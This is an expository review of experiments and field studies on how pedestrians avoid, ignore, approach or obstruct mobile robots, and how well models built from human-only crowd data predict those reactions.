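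The timing of the turn also raises a doubt. At 1.4 metres per second, a robot two metres from the crossing point reaches it in about 1.4 seconds. Olivier and colleagues' pairs had nearly finished adjusting by then. If the people in the gymnasium adjusted as early, many had decided to go first before they could see the robot make room for them. They may have learned from earlier trials what to expect, since each person met the moving robot 28 times.

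Participants may also have learned this from the instructions. In the first experiment, the researchers told them that a moving "obstacle" could interfere with them. In the second, the researchers said it was a robot that could adapt its path to theirs. People might well step in front of a robot they expect to adapt, though few would step in front of a moving obstacle. Vassallo and colleagues do cite an experiment in which people who met a robot face to face behaved similarly whether or not anyone had told them its path in advance. This weakens the objection only a little, because people can know a robot's path without knowing that it will make room for them.

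The samples are also small. The first experiment has 243 trials but only seven people, and Vassallo and colleagues do not say how many of the 70 cases of giving way came from each person. Each participant was ahead in about sixteen close encounters. Each of the seven may have given way in about ten of these, or four or five cautious people may have given way nearly every time and the others never. In the latter case, seven different volunteers could have produced a quite different percentage. This is less of a concern in the second experiment, where nine of the ten participants gave up a lead at least once. Neither paper reports that any participant met both versions of the robot, and neither tests the difference between the two experiments statistically.

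Another problem with the human baseline is that both people in Olivier and colleagues' pairs were free to adjust. A fair comparison for the passive robot would be a person who doesn't make room. In *Adjustments of Speed and Path when Avoiding Collisions with Another Pedestrian*, Huber, Su and colleagues (2014) tested ten people with such a person, a 25-year-old man who walked straight ahead at a constant speed and had been told not to avoid anyone. He crossed their paths at 45, 90 and 135 degrees. In about 450 crossings, participants passed in front of him only three times.

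| Who or what crossed the walker's path | How it moved | What participants knew | Who gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant (Olivier and colleagues) | Both people adjusted | No instructions about speed or path | Almost always the person who was behind |
| A trained experimenter (Huber and colleagues) | Straight on | He would not react | Participants, in all but 3 of about 450 crossings |
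| A robot, first experiment (Vassallo and colleagues) | Straight on | An "obstacle" might interfere | Participants who were ahead, in 70 of 174 trials |
| The same robot, second experiment (Vassallo and colleagues) | Turned to make room | The robot could adapt | Participants who were ahead, in 22 of 166 trials |

Huber and colleagues' result supports the idea that motion matters, since people gave way almost every time to a man who behaved like the passive robot. But the researchers had told participants that he would not react. He also timed his walk to put the two on an exact collision course, so no participant began with a clear lead. The experiment therefore does not show whether people would yield to him when they were 30 centimetres ahead, which was a typical lead among those who yielded to the robot.

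Even when the robot followed the human rule, people did not respond to it entirely as they would to another person. Walkers who were on course to cross first gave way 13% of the time, which they almost never do with each other. In these trials the robot had already planned to pass behind them, so both were trying to let the other go first. The median clearance was 0.71 metres, compared with 1.08 metres when the walker kept the lead and 1.14 when the robot did. People also took longer to adjust, though nobody got stuck. The two larger clearances exceed the 0.86 metres that Olivier and colleagues' pairs aimed for on average, though the robot's own detour accounts for some of the difference. Human-only data would have been a better guide for a designer to the crossing order than to the distances.

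### Later experiments

Vassallo and colleagues proposed repeating the work with a humanoid robot, with eye tracking and with several walkers at once. No direct repetition with a real robot seems to have appeared. Several later studies are relevant to parts of the explanation, but their findings do not all agree.

Some evidence from virtual reality counts against the idea that the robot's motion alone made walkers in the gymnasium give way. In *Influence of path curvature on collision avoidance behaviour between two walkers*, participants met virtual people who followed straight lines or arcs of fixed radius. There were few collisions and few inversions of the crossing order overall, although tighter curves produced more inversions when the virtual person approached from in front. Virtual people on fixed paths move much as the passive robot did but look human. If motion alone were the cause,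 participants should often have given up their leads here too. Perhaps the human appearance reassured them. The result also fits the idea that participants in the gymnasium were afraid of being hurt, since a virtual person cannot injure anyone.

Another virtual experiment suggests that appearance matters less for the decision itself. *Limb movements of another pedestrian affect crossing distance but not path planning* found that a virtual pedestrian's limb movements changed how much room people left but not how they planned their route. This agrees with Vassallo and colleagues' view that the human avoidance rule concerns the path of a single point across the floor, which a wheeled robot can follow as well as a person. It would also explain why the crossing order in the second experiment was nearly the same with a robot as with a person, even though the robot had no human body.

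To separate motion from appearance properly, researchers would have to show people the same movement with a person's body and with a robot's. *Toward Virtual Reality-based Evaluation of Robot Navigation among People* (Grzeskowiak, Babel and colleagues, 2020) describes equipment that could be adapted for this. A real robot and a real person move in separate physical spaces, so they cannot collide, while their avatars meet in a shared virtual space. The team also ran the same simple task in real and virtual conditions to estimate how much virtual reality changes the results. That comparison matters here because fear of a physical collision is one proposed reason for giving way.

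Another approach is to keep the robot's body and change who controls it. In *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), 32 participants walked towards a robot in a hallway 3.2 metres wide. Sometimes software drove the robot and sometimes a trained operator did, without the participants' knowledge. Any difference in their response should therefore come from the robot's motion. But the participant and the robot met head-on, so there was no question of which would cross first. The researchers also fixed the robot's speed, because operators in the pilot tests frequently slowed down. This made the conditions easier to compare, but it prevented the operators from slowing down, which is the main thing people do at first when they let someone else pass.

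Studies of other machines also suggest that how a machine moves affects how much room an encounter takes. Harada, Yoshitake and Shino (2024), in *Pedestrian’s Avoidance Behavior Characteristics Against Autonomous Personal Mobility Vehicles for Smooth Avoidance*, concluded that an autonomous personal mobility vehicle can pass pedestrians in less space if its software controls how quickly it turns. Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2021), in *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human*, had a humanoid and a non-humanoid robot pass people at different distances. They were studying how much space people need to feel comfortable, so their experiments do not show whether a humanoid would have kept its place in the crossing order more or less often.

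Vassallo and colleagues expect people to behave differently outside the laboratory. Passers-by in a station hall can't assume, as participants in an experiment do, that researchers have made the robot safe. They also have to avoid other people at the same time, while each volunteer in the gymnasium met one robot in an otherwise empty space.

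## Avoiding collisions with a small indoor robot

People may have given way to the robot in the gymnasium because they were afraid of getting hurt. *A Study in Zucker* (Day and Karamouzas, 2024) used a much less threatening robot, a TurtleBot 2 that was 42 centimetres tall and never moved faster than half a metre per second. The study tested programs that predict where people will walk and a mathematical law of how people avoid each other, both derived from data on people alone. Near the robot, the programs still worked fairly well, but the law did not hold when a collision was close.

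### Six people in a lobby

The participants were six graduate students, three on each of two days. They walked between cones in a lobby six metres square, wearing baseball caps fitted with trackers from a virtual-reality system. The seven scenes included crossing paths, overtaking and meeting head-on. The researchers repeated the scenes without a robot and with a robot steered by three different programs, and did not tell the students that the programs differed. The dataset contains 309 human and 97 robot paths, about 25 minutes in all.

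One program drove the robot straight to its goal at a constant speed, whatever people did. The other two were designed to anticipate collisions. CADRL had learned to steer by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). NH-TTC repeatedly chose the motion that minimized a function based on time to collision.

### A law derived from human crowds

In Helbing and Molnár's model, the push between two walkers depends on the distance between them. *Universal power law governing pedestrian interactions* (Karamouzas, Skinner and Guy, 2014) found that distance predicts people's reactions poorly. People walking side by side hardly react to each other, while people on course to collide react strongly even when they are far apart. Time to collision, written $\tau$, predicted reactions much better. At the same $\tau$, people behaved alike whether they approached each other quickly or slowly.

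To derive the law, they first calculated $\tau$ for each pair of people at each moment in recordings from ETH, UCY and a laboratory where crowds squeezed through a narrow passage. They treated each person as a disc with a radius of 0.1 metres, about the least room someone can take up by turning sideways. The calculation gave the frequency of each time to collision, $P(\tau)$.

A short time to collision might be rare because people avoid it, or just because few people were heading towards each other. To separate the two, Karamouzas and colleagues shuffled the times in the recordings. Every position and velocity stayed the same but moved to a random moment, so the shuffled crowd mixed people who had never met and could not have avoided each other. If $P_0(\tau)$ is the frequency in the shuffled crowd, then

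$$g(\tau)=\frac{P(\tau)}{P_0(\tau)}, \qquad E(\tau)\propto \ln\frac{1}{g(\tau)} .$$

The ratio $g$ is 1 if people do nothing to avoid a situation and close to 0 if they nearly always avoid it. The logarithm converts $g$ into an "interaction energy" $E$, by analogy with physics, where particles are rarely found in high-energy states.

Suppose the shuffled crowd contains 1,000 cases in which a collision is one second away, and the real crowd contains 800. Then $g$ is 0.8 and the energy is $\ln(1/0.8)$, or about 0.22. If the real crowd contains only 410 cases at half a second for every 1,000 in the shuffled crowd, the energy is about 0.89, so halving the time to collision has quadrupled the energy.

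The real data follow this pattern closely. The energy rose as $1/\tau^{2.05}$ outdoors and $1/\tau^{2.02}$ in the narrow passage, although the two kinds of crowd looked quite different. Karamouzas and colleagues therefore proposed

$$E(\tau)=\frac{k}{\tau^{2}}\,e^{-\tau/\tau_0},$$

where $k$ sets the units and $\tau_0$ is about three seconds. The exponential makes the energy fade for collisions that are far off.

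Designers can turn the energy into a force that moves simulated people. With the settings that Karamouzas and colleagues used, if two people walk straight towards each other, both at 1.3 metres per second, each feels a push of about 1 metre per second squared when the collision is one second away. The push grows to about 8.5 at half a second and 41 at 0.3 seconds, over four times the acceleration of gravity. Simulated people therefore turn aside or slow down well before they get that close. Later work has built on the law. For example, *Body and mind* (2022) uses a similar energy in a larger model of how pedestrians choose their motion.

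### Predicting where people will walk

Day and Karamouzas had too few recordings to train a prediction program, so they trained two existing ones, Trajectron++ and SocialVAE, on a UCY scene of students on a campus. The programs received two seconds of movement from the lobby and predicted the next 3.2 seconds. The constant-velocity model had an average displacement error of 0.20 metres, compared with 0.16 for Trajectron++ and 0.15 for SocialVAE. The final errors were 0.40, 0.31 and 0.30 metres respectively. Day and Karamouzas had expected the constant-velocity model to do better than the two programs, because people in the lobby had little reason to make complicated movements.

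The programs beat the simple model near a robot without having learned from any recording of one, but they beat it by much more on UCY. The robot may have caused this difference, though other causes are possible. The programs had learned from one of the UCY scenes, and a lobby where people mostly walk straight leaves them less room to improve on the simple model. Day and Karamouzas had also recorded the same students in the same lobby without the robot, but they reported prediction errors only for the trials with it. Errors for the other trials could have helped to settle the question.

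The scoring also favoured the trained programs. Each made five predictions, and only the best one counted, while the constant-velocity model made only one. Suppose a walker is equally likely to end up 0.4 metres to the left or to the right of a straight path. The constant-velocity model misses by 0.4 metres every time. A program that always predicts the same five points, spread evenly from 0.4 metres left to 0.4 metres right, gets a perfect score without predicting which way the walker will go. A robot has to act before the best prediction can be identified, so the programs' advantage may be smaller in use than in the scoring.

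### When a collision is close

Day and Karamouzas also measured the interaction energy between people and the robot. As they do with each other, people ignored collisions more than about 1.5 seconds away and avoided nearer ones more strongly. But when a collision was less than about 0.3 seconds away, the energy between people in UCY rose without limit, while near the robot it levelled off. People were more willing to head towards an imminent collision with the robot than with another person, although Day and Karamouzas had expected them to be more cautious around the robot.

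When a student walks towards the robot at 1.1 metres per second and the robot is moving at its top speed, 0.3 seconds is a gap of about half a metre. There were several near misses but no collisions. Day and Karamouzas suggest that a slow, unintimidating robot can cause only limited discomfort, and note that people typically step over robot vacuum cleaners. They warn that the result may not apply to larger or faster robots.

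The contrast between limited and unlimited energy is probably too sharp. Karamouzas and colleagues had reported that the energy between people also levels off when a collision is less than about 0.2 seconds away, probably because nobody can react faster than that. For the outdoor crowds, which include the UCY scenes, they fitted the law only from 0.4 seconds upwards because the data for shorter times were too noisy. A more cautious reading is that people let the small robot get closer to a collision than they let each other.

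Even this reading depends on comparing a lobby in South Carolina with streets and a campus in other countries, because Day and Karamouzas did not compare the robot with pairs of people in their own lobby. The method also assumes that the crowd's density and speed stay roughly steady, but in the lobby everyone started on a signal, in scenes designed to bring them into conflict. This could produce more near-collisions than expected from shuffled data, making the energy look lower than it was. Like the volunteers in the gymnasium, the students knew they were in a study.

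If the finding holds, simulations based on the crowd law are misleading for small robots. The simulated people would keep well clear of a cleaning robot, so its designer would see few of the late sidesteps that the robot will encounter in a real building. Day and Karamouzas suggest that a model for such robots should combine a force that depends on distance with one that depends on time to collision.

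Crowd data worked for prediction but not for close encounters in the same lobby, partly because average error barely reflects rare events. If a program's error is 0.15 metres in general but doubles in the 2% of cases where a collision is close, its average rises only to 0.153 metres. Another reason is that a prediction program is given the last two seconds of a person's movement. If the person has already begun to slow down for the robot, the program can continue that movement without knowing the cause, whereas a simulation has to generate the reaction itself.

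### Robots that anticipate people

Day and Karamouzas expected people to be safer and quicker around the two anticipating programs than around the one that drove straight. They compared the programs in four of the scenes and reported the following average times, in seconds, for people to reach their goals.

| Scene | No robot | Driving straight | CADRL | NH-TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular | 10.5 | 12.1 | 10.9 | 11.0 |
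| Adjacent | 10.5 | 11.4 | 11.2 | 11.8 |
| Opposite | 10.5 | 11.4 | 12.3 | 11.9 |
| Intersection | 9.5 | 10.8 | 11.1 | 11.6 |

The robot delayed people by roughly a second whichever program steered it, and no program was significantly better than another on any measure. Day and Karamouzas defined safety as the share of time when no collision was less than 1.5 seconds away. In the first three scenes, it was 99% without the robot and between 87% and 93% with it. The trials without the robot had one fewer body to avoid, which might explain some of the delay and the drop in safety. To find out, the researchers would have had to put another person in the robot's place.

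Day and Karamouzas think the anticipating robots sometimes confused people. When both sides adjust, each has to guess what the other will do. People soon notice when a robot is driving straight, and can make a small correction early. NH-TTC's cost function draws on the law of human crowds, but following that law did not make the robot noticeably easier to walk around, which matters for designers who want robots to copy pedestrians.

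The result seems to conflict with the gymnasium experiments, where people kept their place in the crossing order much more often once the robot made room for them. The two findings could both hold if people have to work out how to deal with a large, fast robot but can easily get around a small, slow one. Alternatively, the anticipating programs may have helped, but six students were too few to show it. The analysis did not separate differences between the students from differences between the programs, which makes a modest benefit harder to detect.

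### Newer tests of programs trained on crowds

Prediction programs trained on crowds have had mixed results near robots in later tests. *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction* (Aslam, Derajic and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable test, in which a delivery robot used a program trained only on ETH. The program's average error near the robot was 0.53 metres, lower than its 0.64 metres on ETH itself. With three people around, its error was 0.56 metres, compared with 0.94 for the constant-velocity model. The robot also kept further from people, with an average closest distance of 0.26 metres instead of 0.19, but it took about 14% longer to reach its goal.

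The experiment had only 20 runs, with one to three people walking set routes. Each prediction method had its own ten runs, so the two methods predicted different walks. The constant-velocity model also had a surprisingly large average error of 1.66 metres with a single pedestrian. Someone walking a set route alone should be the easiest case for it, so the robot may have measured that person's speed poorly.

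*How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result with 80 people, using the tower-building experiment behind *Bi3*. A program trained on UCY data from a shopping street had a larger average error than the constant-velocity model at both sites, with 1.20 metres compared with 1.15 in Michigan and 1.09 compared with 0.93 in Toulouse. Here each method made a single prediction, so the trained program had no advantage from extra guesses.

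The task may explain much of this failure. People who stop, turn and reach for blocks move differently from people on a shopping street, whether or not a robot is present. In early trials, participants preferred the robot when its program had been trained on the shopping-street data rather than on JRDB, which was recorded from a robot. Data from people around machines are not necessarily better if they come from a different kind of place and task.

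Stratton and colleagues also found that people and the robot together got less done when the average prediction error was lower. One problem is that this measure treats overestimates and underestimates of a person's walking speed the same. If a program underestimates the speed, the robot may try to pass in front of the person without enough time and block the way.

Their measurements of who avoided whom fit the findings from the lobby. At both sites, people did less than the robot to prevent collisions. In Michigan, where the robot was much lighter, people's movements on average made a collision slightly more likely, whereas in Toulouse people helped a little to prevent one. We would expect this difference if people take less trouble to avoid small robots, but the participants and the country also differed.

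*On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* reports a test of two programs trained on ETH and UCY and applied to the robot recordings from Linz without retraining. Their average errors rose from 0.45 metres on the original datasets to 0.98 and 1.01 metres on the robot recordings. However, the robot's sensors produced noisy, broken tracks, while people had checked the positions in ETH and UCY, and the test did not include a constant-velocity model for comparison. It is therefore hard to say how much of the increase came from the way people behaved, so the result is not strong evidence against using crowd data as a substitute.

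Some of the increase may also come from the new place, as it did in the atrium. *TrajEvo* (2025) gives another example without a robot. In a test on the Stanford Drone Dataset, simple rules found by a search that used a language model beat all the neural networks tested. Both the rules and the networks were developed on the ETH and UCY datasets.

Agrawal and colleagues added the PeRoI recordings to a program's training data, which reduced its average error from 0.20 to 0.17 metres. But these averages come from the ETH and UCY scenes, where there is no robot, and most of the paths in PeRoI were also recorded without one, so the improvement shows only that more data on walking helps. Agrawal and colleagues tested the effect of a robot more directly by adding a force to the social force model that pushes simulated people away from the robot. This reduced the model's error on JRDB from 0.41 to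 0.34 metres but barely changed it on PeRoI, from 1.118 to 1.117. A more elaborate model with learned forces did much better on both, but it also did better on ETH, so much of its advantage probably has nothing to do with robots.

In *SICNav-Diffusion*, Samavi, Lem and colleagues (2025) instead trained their programs on data about people around machines, starting with JRDB and then adjusting the programs with data from their own robot. In 240 laboratory runs with one to three people, all three trained programs predicted people's movements better than a baseline that extended each person's current velocity. Samavi and colleagues did not run versions of the programs trained only on crowds, so the results do not show how much the robot data contributed.

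None of these studies ran a fair test, which would train one program on crowds and another on people around robots, with the same amount of data from similar places, and have each make a single prediction in the same encounters. *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* (October 2026) compares a program meant for robots with eight other methods on the crowd datasets ETH and UCY, and reports the lowest errors for its own program. The program's predictions follow people closely when they walk straight but round off sharp turns, which a robot needs to foresee when someone sidesteps it at the last moment.

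## Robots among pedestrians in crowds and public places

In the gymnasium and the lobby, people had somewhere to go and only had to get past the robot. A delivery robot in a busy station hall meets dozens of people at once. Most people in public places keep walking when they meet a robot, much as one would predict from human-only data. But some will stop to film it or step into its path on purpose, and these responses are rare in such data.

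### A crowd and a robot at a gate

In *From HRI to CRI*, Zhang, Amirian and colleagues sent 28 people through a gate 2.2 metres wide with one of two machines. The first was Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, which an operator steered remotely. The second was an electric wheelchair with a person sitting in it. It represented a smart wheelchair, which combines its user's steering with a computer's, but an expert driver did all the steering.

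The group walked through the gate five times in each of four conditions: without a machine, with Pepper at about 0.5 metres per second, with the wheelchair at the same speed, and with the wheelchair at about 1 metre per second. The researchers changed people's starting positions between runs but used the same five arrangements in every condition, so starting positions could not explain differences between conditions.

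An overhead camera recorded everyone's path, and the analysis covered the area from two metres before the gate to half a metre after it. Zhang and colleagues measured how fast and how directly people walked, and how closely they packed together. They also measured the time between the first and last person passing, and used the signed minimal predicted distance to find out who changed places with the machine.

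With either machine in the crowd, people walked more slowly and took longer to get through. People within about two metres of the machine were slower than those further away. People still walked quite directly, with the straight-line distance being at least 85% of the distance they walked. Data from the runs without a machine would therefore have been a fair guide to how directly people walked, but overestimated their speed.

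Some of the delay may have arisen simply because each robot added a 29th body to the crowd and moved at 0.5 metres per second, less than half of normal walking speed. A person walking through the gate that slowly would also have held people up. The experiment did not include such a person, so it cannot separate the effect of a robot from that of any slow obstacle.

People treated Pepper and the slow wheelchair differently even though both moved at the same speed, so speed does not explain the difference. About half of the people behind the machine kept the place in the order that their position and speed predicted. Of those who changed places, more than 80% overtook Pepper, while more than 80% let the wheelchair go first, whichever speed it moved at. People also packed more closely around Pepper. Afterwards, 73% reported that they had avoided the wheelchair as they would a person, but 54%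 reported that they had avoided Pepper differently from a person.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people follow social rules when they see a wheelchair driver who seems to have difficulty walking. The wheelchair's size may also have affected how people behaved, since a wide machine is hard to overtake in a narrow gate. Ordinary pedestrian recordings would be a poor guide to how people behave around wheelchairs or robots, because they include few wheelchairs and no robots.

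Although people overtook Pepper, the crowd took longer to clear the gate with Pepper than with the wheelchair. Perhaps people who squeeze past a robot get in each other's way, while a queue behind a wheelchair keeps moving. The differences are less certain than the statistics suggest, because the analysis treats each 0.8-second path segment as a separate observation. The runs with a machine produced 1,886 segments, but all of them came from the same 28 people.

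The result seems to conflict with the first gymnasium experiment, in which people often gave way to a robot that ignored them. Zhang and colleagues attribute the contrast to the type of robot. But the gymnasium robot crossed people's paths at 1.4 metres per second, nearly three times Pepper's speed, while Pepper moved in the same direction as everyone else. People may have given way more often in the gymnasium because stepping in front of a fast robot takes much more nerve than overtaking a slow one.

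### People who avoid, ignore or approach a robot

The people at the gate had been told to walk through it, but for the PeRoI dataset, Agrawal and colleagues recorded people going about their day. Over two weeks they collected 142 hours of data from cameras above a path crossing by two office entrances and an open space at a university. They used three robots: the HSR, a service robot with an arm; the MPO700, an industrial platform; and the four-legged Go1. All three stood still in some recordings, and in others an operator steered the Go1.

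Agrawal and colleagues count 3,071 of the 18,669 paths in PeRoI (16.45%) as interactions between a pedestrian and a robot. This is close to the number of paths recorded with a robot present (3,208), and most of these people did not noticeably react to the robot.

Software labelled people as attracted if they were within three metres of the robot and the robot was within a cone around their walking direction. It labelled them as avoiding the robot if the robot was outside the cone and they had turned away from it by more than a set angle. It labelled everyone else as neutral. The neutral share in the table below is 100% minus the other two shares.

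| Robot | Paths | Attraction | Avoidance | Neutral | Average distance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSR, standing | 1,090 | 4.4% | 27.2% | 68.4% | 3.05 m |
| MPO700, standing | 837 | 1.6% | 34.0% | 64.4% | 3.26 m |
| Go1, standing | 1,021 | 7.8% | 26.4% | 65.8% | 3.24 m |
| Go1, moving | 260 | 8.0% | 26.1% | 65.9% | 3.41 m |

Weighted by the number of paths, about 5% of people were attracted to the robot, 29% avoided it and 66% were neutral. The large neutral share helps designers who rely on human-only data, because a forecast that ignores the robot should work about as well for these people as it does elsewhere.

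The labels are rough, though. Someone whose normal route leads straight towards the robot can count as attracted. Someone who slows down to stare at it without turning counts as neutral. Researchers could find out how often people get each label by chance by running the software on the 15,461 paths without a robot, as if one were there. Agrawal and colleagues do not report such a test.

The analysis may also have missed some of the most curious people. The researchers first removed paths shorter than 3.5 metres and paths with loops, because these were unusable for training. This would have excluded anyone who walked around the robot to inspect it from all sides.

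Human-only data cover attraction less well than any other response to robots. People walk towards friends, and Helbing and Molnár's original model has a term for attraction to friends, street artists and window displays, but pedestrians rarely leave their route to inspect a passing stranger. The ETH and UCY datasets therefore contain few examples of this behaviour, and a program trained on them is likely to predict that someone who turns towards a robot will soon steer away.

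This mistake can matter more than one would expect from a share of 5%. If a hundred people pass a delivery robot in the station hall, about five may head towards it. Someone who walks towards it for five seconds at 1.34 metres per second covers 6.7 metres and may then stand in its way. The robot might wait for the person to move aside while the person waits to see what the robot does.

People's reactions seem to depend on the type of robot. The industrial MPO700 attracted the fewest people and put off the most, while the dog-like Go1 attracted a share about five times as large. The Go1 attracted almost the same share of people whether it moved or stood still. Agrawal and colleagues note that the moving Go1 had the highest attraction rate, but with 260 paths, its lead over the standing Go1 is less than one person.

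### A separate force for the robot

Agrawal and colleagues used the recordings to extend the social force model. The total force on a simulated walker is

$$\mathbf{F}=\mathbf{f}_{\text{goal}}+\mathbf{f}_{\text{obstacles}}+\mathbf{f}_{\text{people}}+\mathbf{f}_{\text{group}}+\mathbf{f}_{\text{robot}} .$$

The group force pulls walkers towards their companions, and the robot force pushes them away from the robot. A separate small neural network calculates each force, and the sum of the forces updates the walker's velocity. The researchers trained each network on paths that show the relevant behaviour, such as people walking in straight lines for the goal network and people steering away from a robot for the robot network.

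The robot force can only push people away, so the simulation represents the other responses differently. For a neutral person, it leaves the robot force out. For an attracted person, it makes the robot the destination for five seconds, then restores the person's original destination. The simulation can therefore show what happens when someone approaches the robot, but it does not predict who will.

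An earlier, simpler version of the robot force barely improved forecasts on PeRoI. The learned model allows a better test because researchers can remove only the robot force. Including that force reduced the average error on PeRoI from 0.753 to 0.744 metres, about 1%. On JRDB, it reduced the error from 0.38 to 0.217 metres, or 43%.

The small gain on PeRoI makes sense if most people ignore the robot. If the average covers the whole dataset and the force helps only with the 920 or so people who avoided a robot, the force improves each of their forecasts by about 18 centimetres. That is a modest gain over roughly nine seconds, even for the people the force is meant to describe.

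The large gain on JRDB is harder to interpret. Agrawal and colleagues count only 28 of its 1,786 paths as interactions with the robot. If the force had improved only those 28 forecasts, each would have had to improve by more than ten metres, which is implausible. Either the force changed the forecasts for many people who showed no reaction to the robot, or the average covers only part of the dataset. The force clearly improves the model's fit to JRDB, but possibly for reasons unrelated to how people respond to robots.

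The simulation also exaggerates how much people avoid some robots, because it gives every robot the strongest repulsion that Agrawal and colleagues found. Simulated people therefore stay as far from a small robot dog as from an industrial platform.

A designer can still use the model to simulate encounters that human-only data leave out. Agrawal and colleagues trained a steering program in the simulation and put it on the HSR. When someone walks towards the robot, it stops and turns to face them, then drives on once they turn away. The team chose this response because a curious person might follow a moving robot and end up even further off course. In the demonstration, however, people acted out the three responses on instruction, which are easier for a robot to recognise than the mild curiosity of a real passer-by.

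### Cleaning robots in an underground passage

In August 2023, researchers filmed people walking through an underground passage in Ulm, Germany, while autonomous cleaning robots worked there. One robot was about a metre high, and the other, a sweeper, was about one and a half metres. Each robot drove in circles at times and at other times followed a rectangular route with more frequent and tighter turns. The researchers analysed two hours of video with 498 pedestrians.

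About 55% of the people in Ulm changed direction when they met a robot, nearly twice the share who avoided a robot in PeRoI. The location may explain much of the difference. People on a wide campus can pass a robot without changing their route, whereas the robots in Ulm covered half of the observed space. The two figures are also not quite comparable, because the Ulm researchers counted any visible change of direction. When a cleaning robot of the same kind worked in a railway station, only about a quarter of passers-by evaded it.

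The larger robot made 64% of people change direction, compared with 48% for the smaller one. The rectangular route made 61% change direction, compared with 48% for the circular one. People may have found the rectangular route harder to predict, or the robot may have got in their way more often. In either case, the robot's motion changed people's paths, as it did in the gymnasium, although here people were free to keep well away.

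The researchers had expected people looking at their phones to change direction more often, and later, than other people. Of the 38 people they classed as distracted, half changed direction, compared with 55% of the others. Among those who changed direction, 2 of 19 distracted people waited until they were within 1.2 metres of the robot, compared with 11 of 254 others. The robots were noisy, so people may have noticed them without looking up.

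This is weak evidence that distraction makes no difference. With 38 people, the true share could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower than the one observed. The coding was also unreliable. A second person coded 12% of the data, and the two coders' agreement was only 0.13 for whether someone was distracted and 0.29 for changes of direction, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The study also didn't observe the same passage without a robot, where some people would have changed direction anyway.

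### Making room for delivery robots

Counting changes of direction does not show who makes room for whom. In *Opening Up Human-Robot Collaboration*, Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti (2025) examined how people and robots make room for each other, using about six hours of video of Starship delivery robots. These robots carry food along pavements in Milton Keynes and Northampton, England. The researchers followed them with two cameras and described selected encounters moment by moment.

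In one encounter, three people walking together met a robot head-on. They spread into an arc, passed around it and regrouped on the other side, while the robot braked and then drove on in much the same direction. By contrast, when a lone pedestrian meets a group, the lone pedestrian usually goes around, which fits what Albeaik and colleagues found.

In another case, a robot steered around some rubbish bags and into the path of someone pushing a buggy. The person moved close to the shop fronts to leave room, but the robot kept coming, so the person had to stop until it had passed. Most people would let someone with a buggy go first where space is tight. The person visibly puffed their cheeks, which suggests that this norm still mattered to them even though the robot did not follow it.

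A third encounter, at the entrance to a shopping centre, shows how people can misread a robot's movements. The robot braked hard for one person who had just crossed in front of it. A second person, who had stopped to let the robot pass, took this as an invitation to go and stepped forward. The robot then started moving again, towards that person's path. People learn from living among other people to treat a stop like this as a signal, but the robot was only reacting to an obstacle.

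Reeves and colleagues prefer to say that people accommodate the robots, because "collaboration" would imply that both sides contribute. If they are right, predictions from human-only data will often be correct that nobody collides but wrong about who avoids the collision. A designer who trained a robot on such data would expect groups to hold their course and lone walkers to go around them, and might not notice how often the robot was relying on everyone else to avoid it.

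Reeves and colleagues selected moments when people and robots came close and clearly affected each other, so the encounters do not show how often such interactions happen. They report that people generally paid the robots no special attention, although many made small adjustments to get past them. The researchers could not tell whether software or a remote operator was driving a robot at a given moment.

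Videos that people post online capture rarer kinds of behaviour. Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users*, analysed 117 TikTok videos of delivery robots. They counted 59 cases of people slowing down or stopping to look, and 28 of people, including drivers, making way. In three cases, pedestrians left the pavement for the road or a lawn to let the robot through.

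In 14 cases the robot was stuck or could not continue alone, and passers-by helped in 13 of them, for example by pushing it free or pressing the button at a crossing. People in ordinary crowd recordings rarely help strangers in these ways, so a forecast based on those recordings would predict that someone walking up to a stranded robot will go around it.

As at the shopping centre, people in the videos sometimes misread what the robot was doing. When one robot stopped on an empty stretch of pavement, the person filming concluded, "It sees me, so it stopped". Another person filmed a robot that kept turning back and forth, assumed they were blocking it and offered to move. People change their paths based on what they think the robot is trying to do, so an explanation from the robot might change their behaviour even if it moved in the same way.

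The counts cannot be used to estimate how often people do these things. Yu and colleagues searched for videos with phrases such as "delivery robot lost" and "delivery robot why", so their sample over-represents robots in trouble. People who film a robot are also more interested in it than most passers-by, and people may behave differently when they know they are on camera.

### People who get in the robot's way on purpose

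In six cases in the TikTok videos, people deliberately stepped in front of a robot to see what it would do. One pretended to tie a shoelace, apparently to hide the test from the robot. Four of the six were filming or knew someone was filming them. Others chased a robot for fun, pretended to kick it or put a drinks can on top of it.

*Why Do Children Abuse Robots?* (2015), a companion paper to *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, describes children in a shopping mall hallway who repeatedly blocked a robot's path and said bad words to it. Some kicked and punched it. Nishiwaki et al. (2024), who studied ways for a robot to express anger, note that in some studies such behaviour came mostly from children, but other researchers have reported it from adults too.

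Crowd models built from human-only data assume that people want to reach their destinations and avoid collisions. A child who keeps stepping in front of a robot wants to get in its way, at least for a while. Making the robot more careful does not solve the problem, because anyone can hold up a machine that always stops. Some pedestrians have already found that they can do this to cautious cars. A simulation that contains only people who want to get past the robot would not reveal this weakness.

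Curiosity can also spread through a crowd. When researchers took a Pepper robot to a shopping mall for a day, children quickly surrounded it once others, especially adults, were interacting with it. People in the gate experiment, who had a task to do, mostly overtook the same kind of robot or stayed behind it. Agrawal and colleagues' simulation does not represent this spread of curiosity either, since its forces do not make the robot more attractive when people gather around it.

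Attraction may also be more common for robots that look human. Zhang and colleagues cite an observation of 1,115 pedestrians around a humanoid robot in a shopping mall, where 31% slowed down or stopped. This is much higher than the 5% in PeRoI, but the figures measure different things, because PeRoI would classify someone who slows down to look without heading towards the robot as neutral. Shoppers may also have more time to stop than people on their way to an office or a lecture.

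### How reactions may change as robots become familiar

Some of these reactions probably depend on novelty. Among the comments Yu and colleagues collected with the TikTok videos, 73 expressed surprise at the robot or asked what it was. When Reeves and colleagues filmed delivery robots in Milton Keynes and Northampton in 2022 and 2023, people mostly did not remark on them. The robots had by then been running in Milton Keynes since 2018 and in Northampton since 2020.

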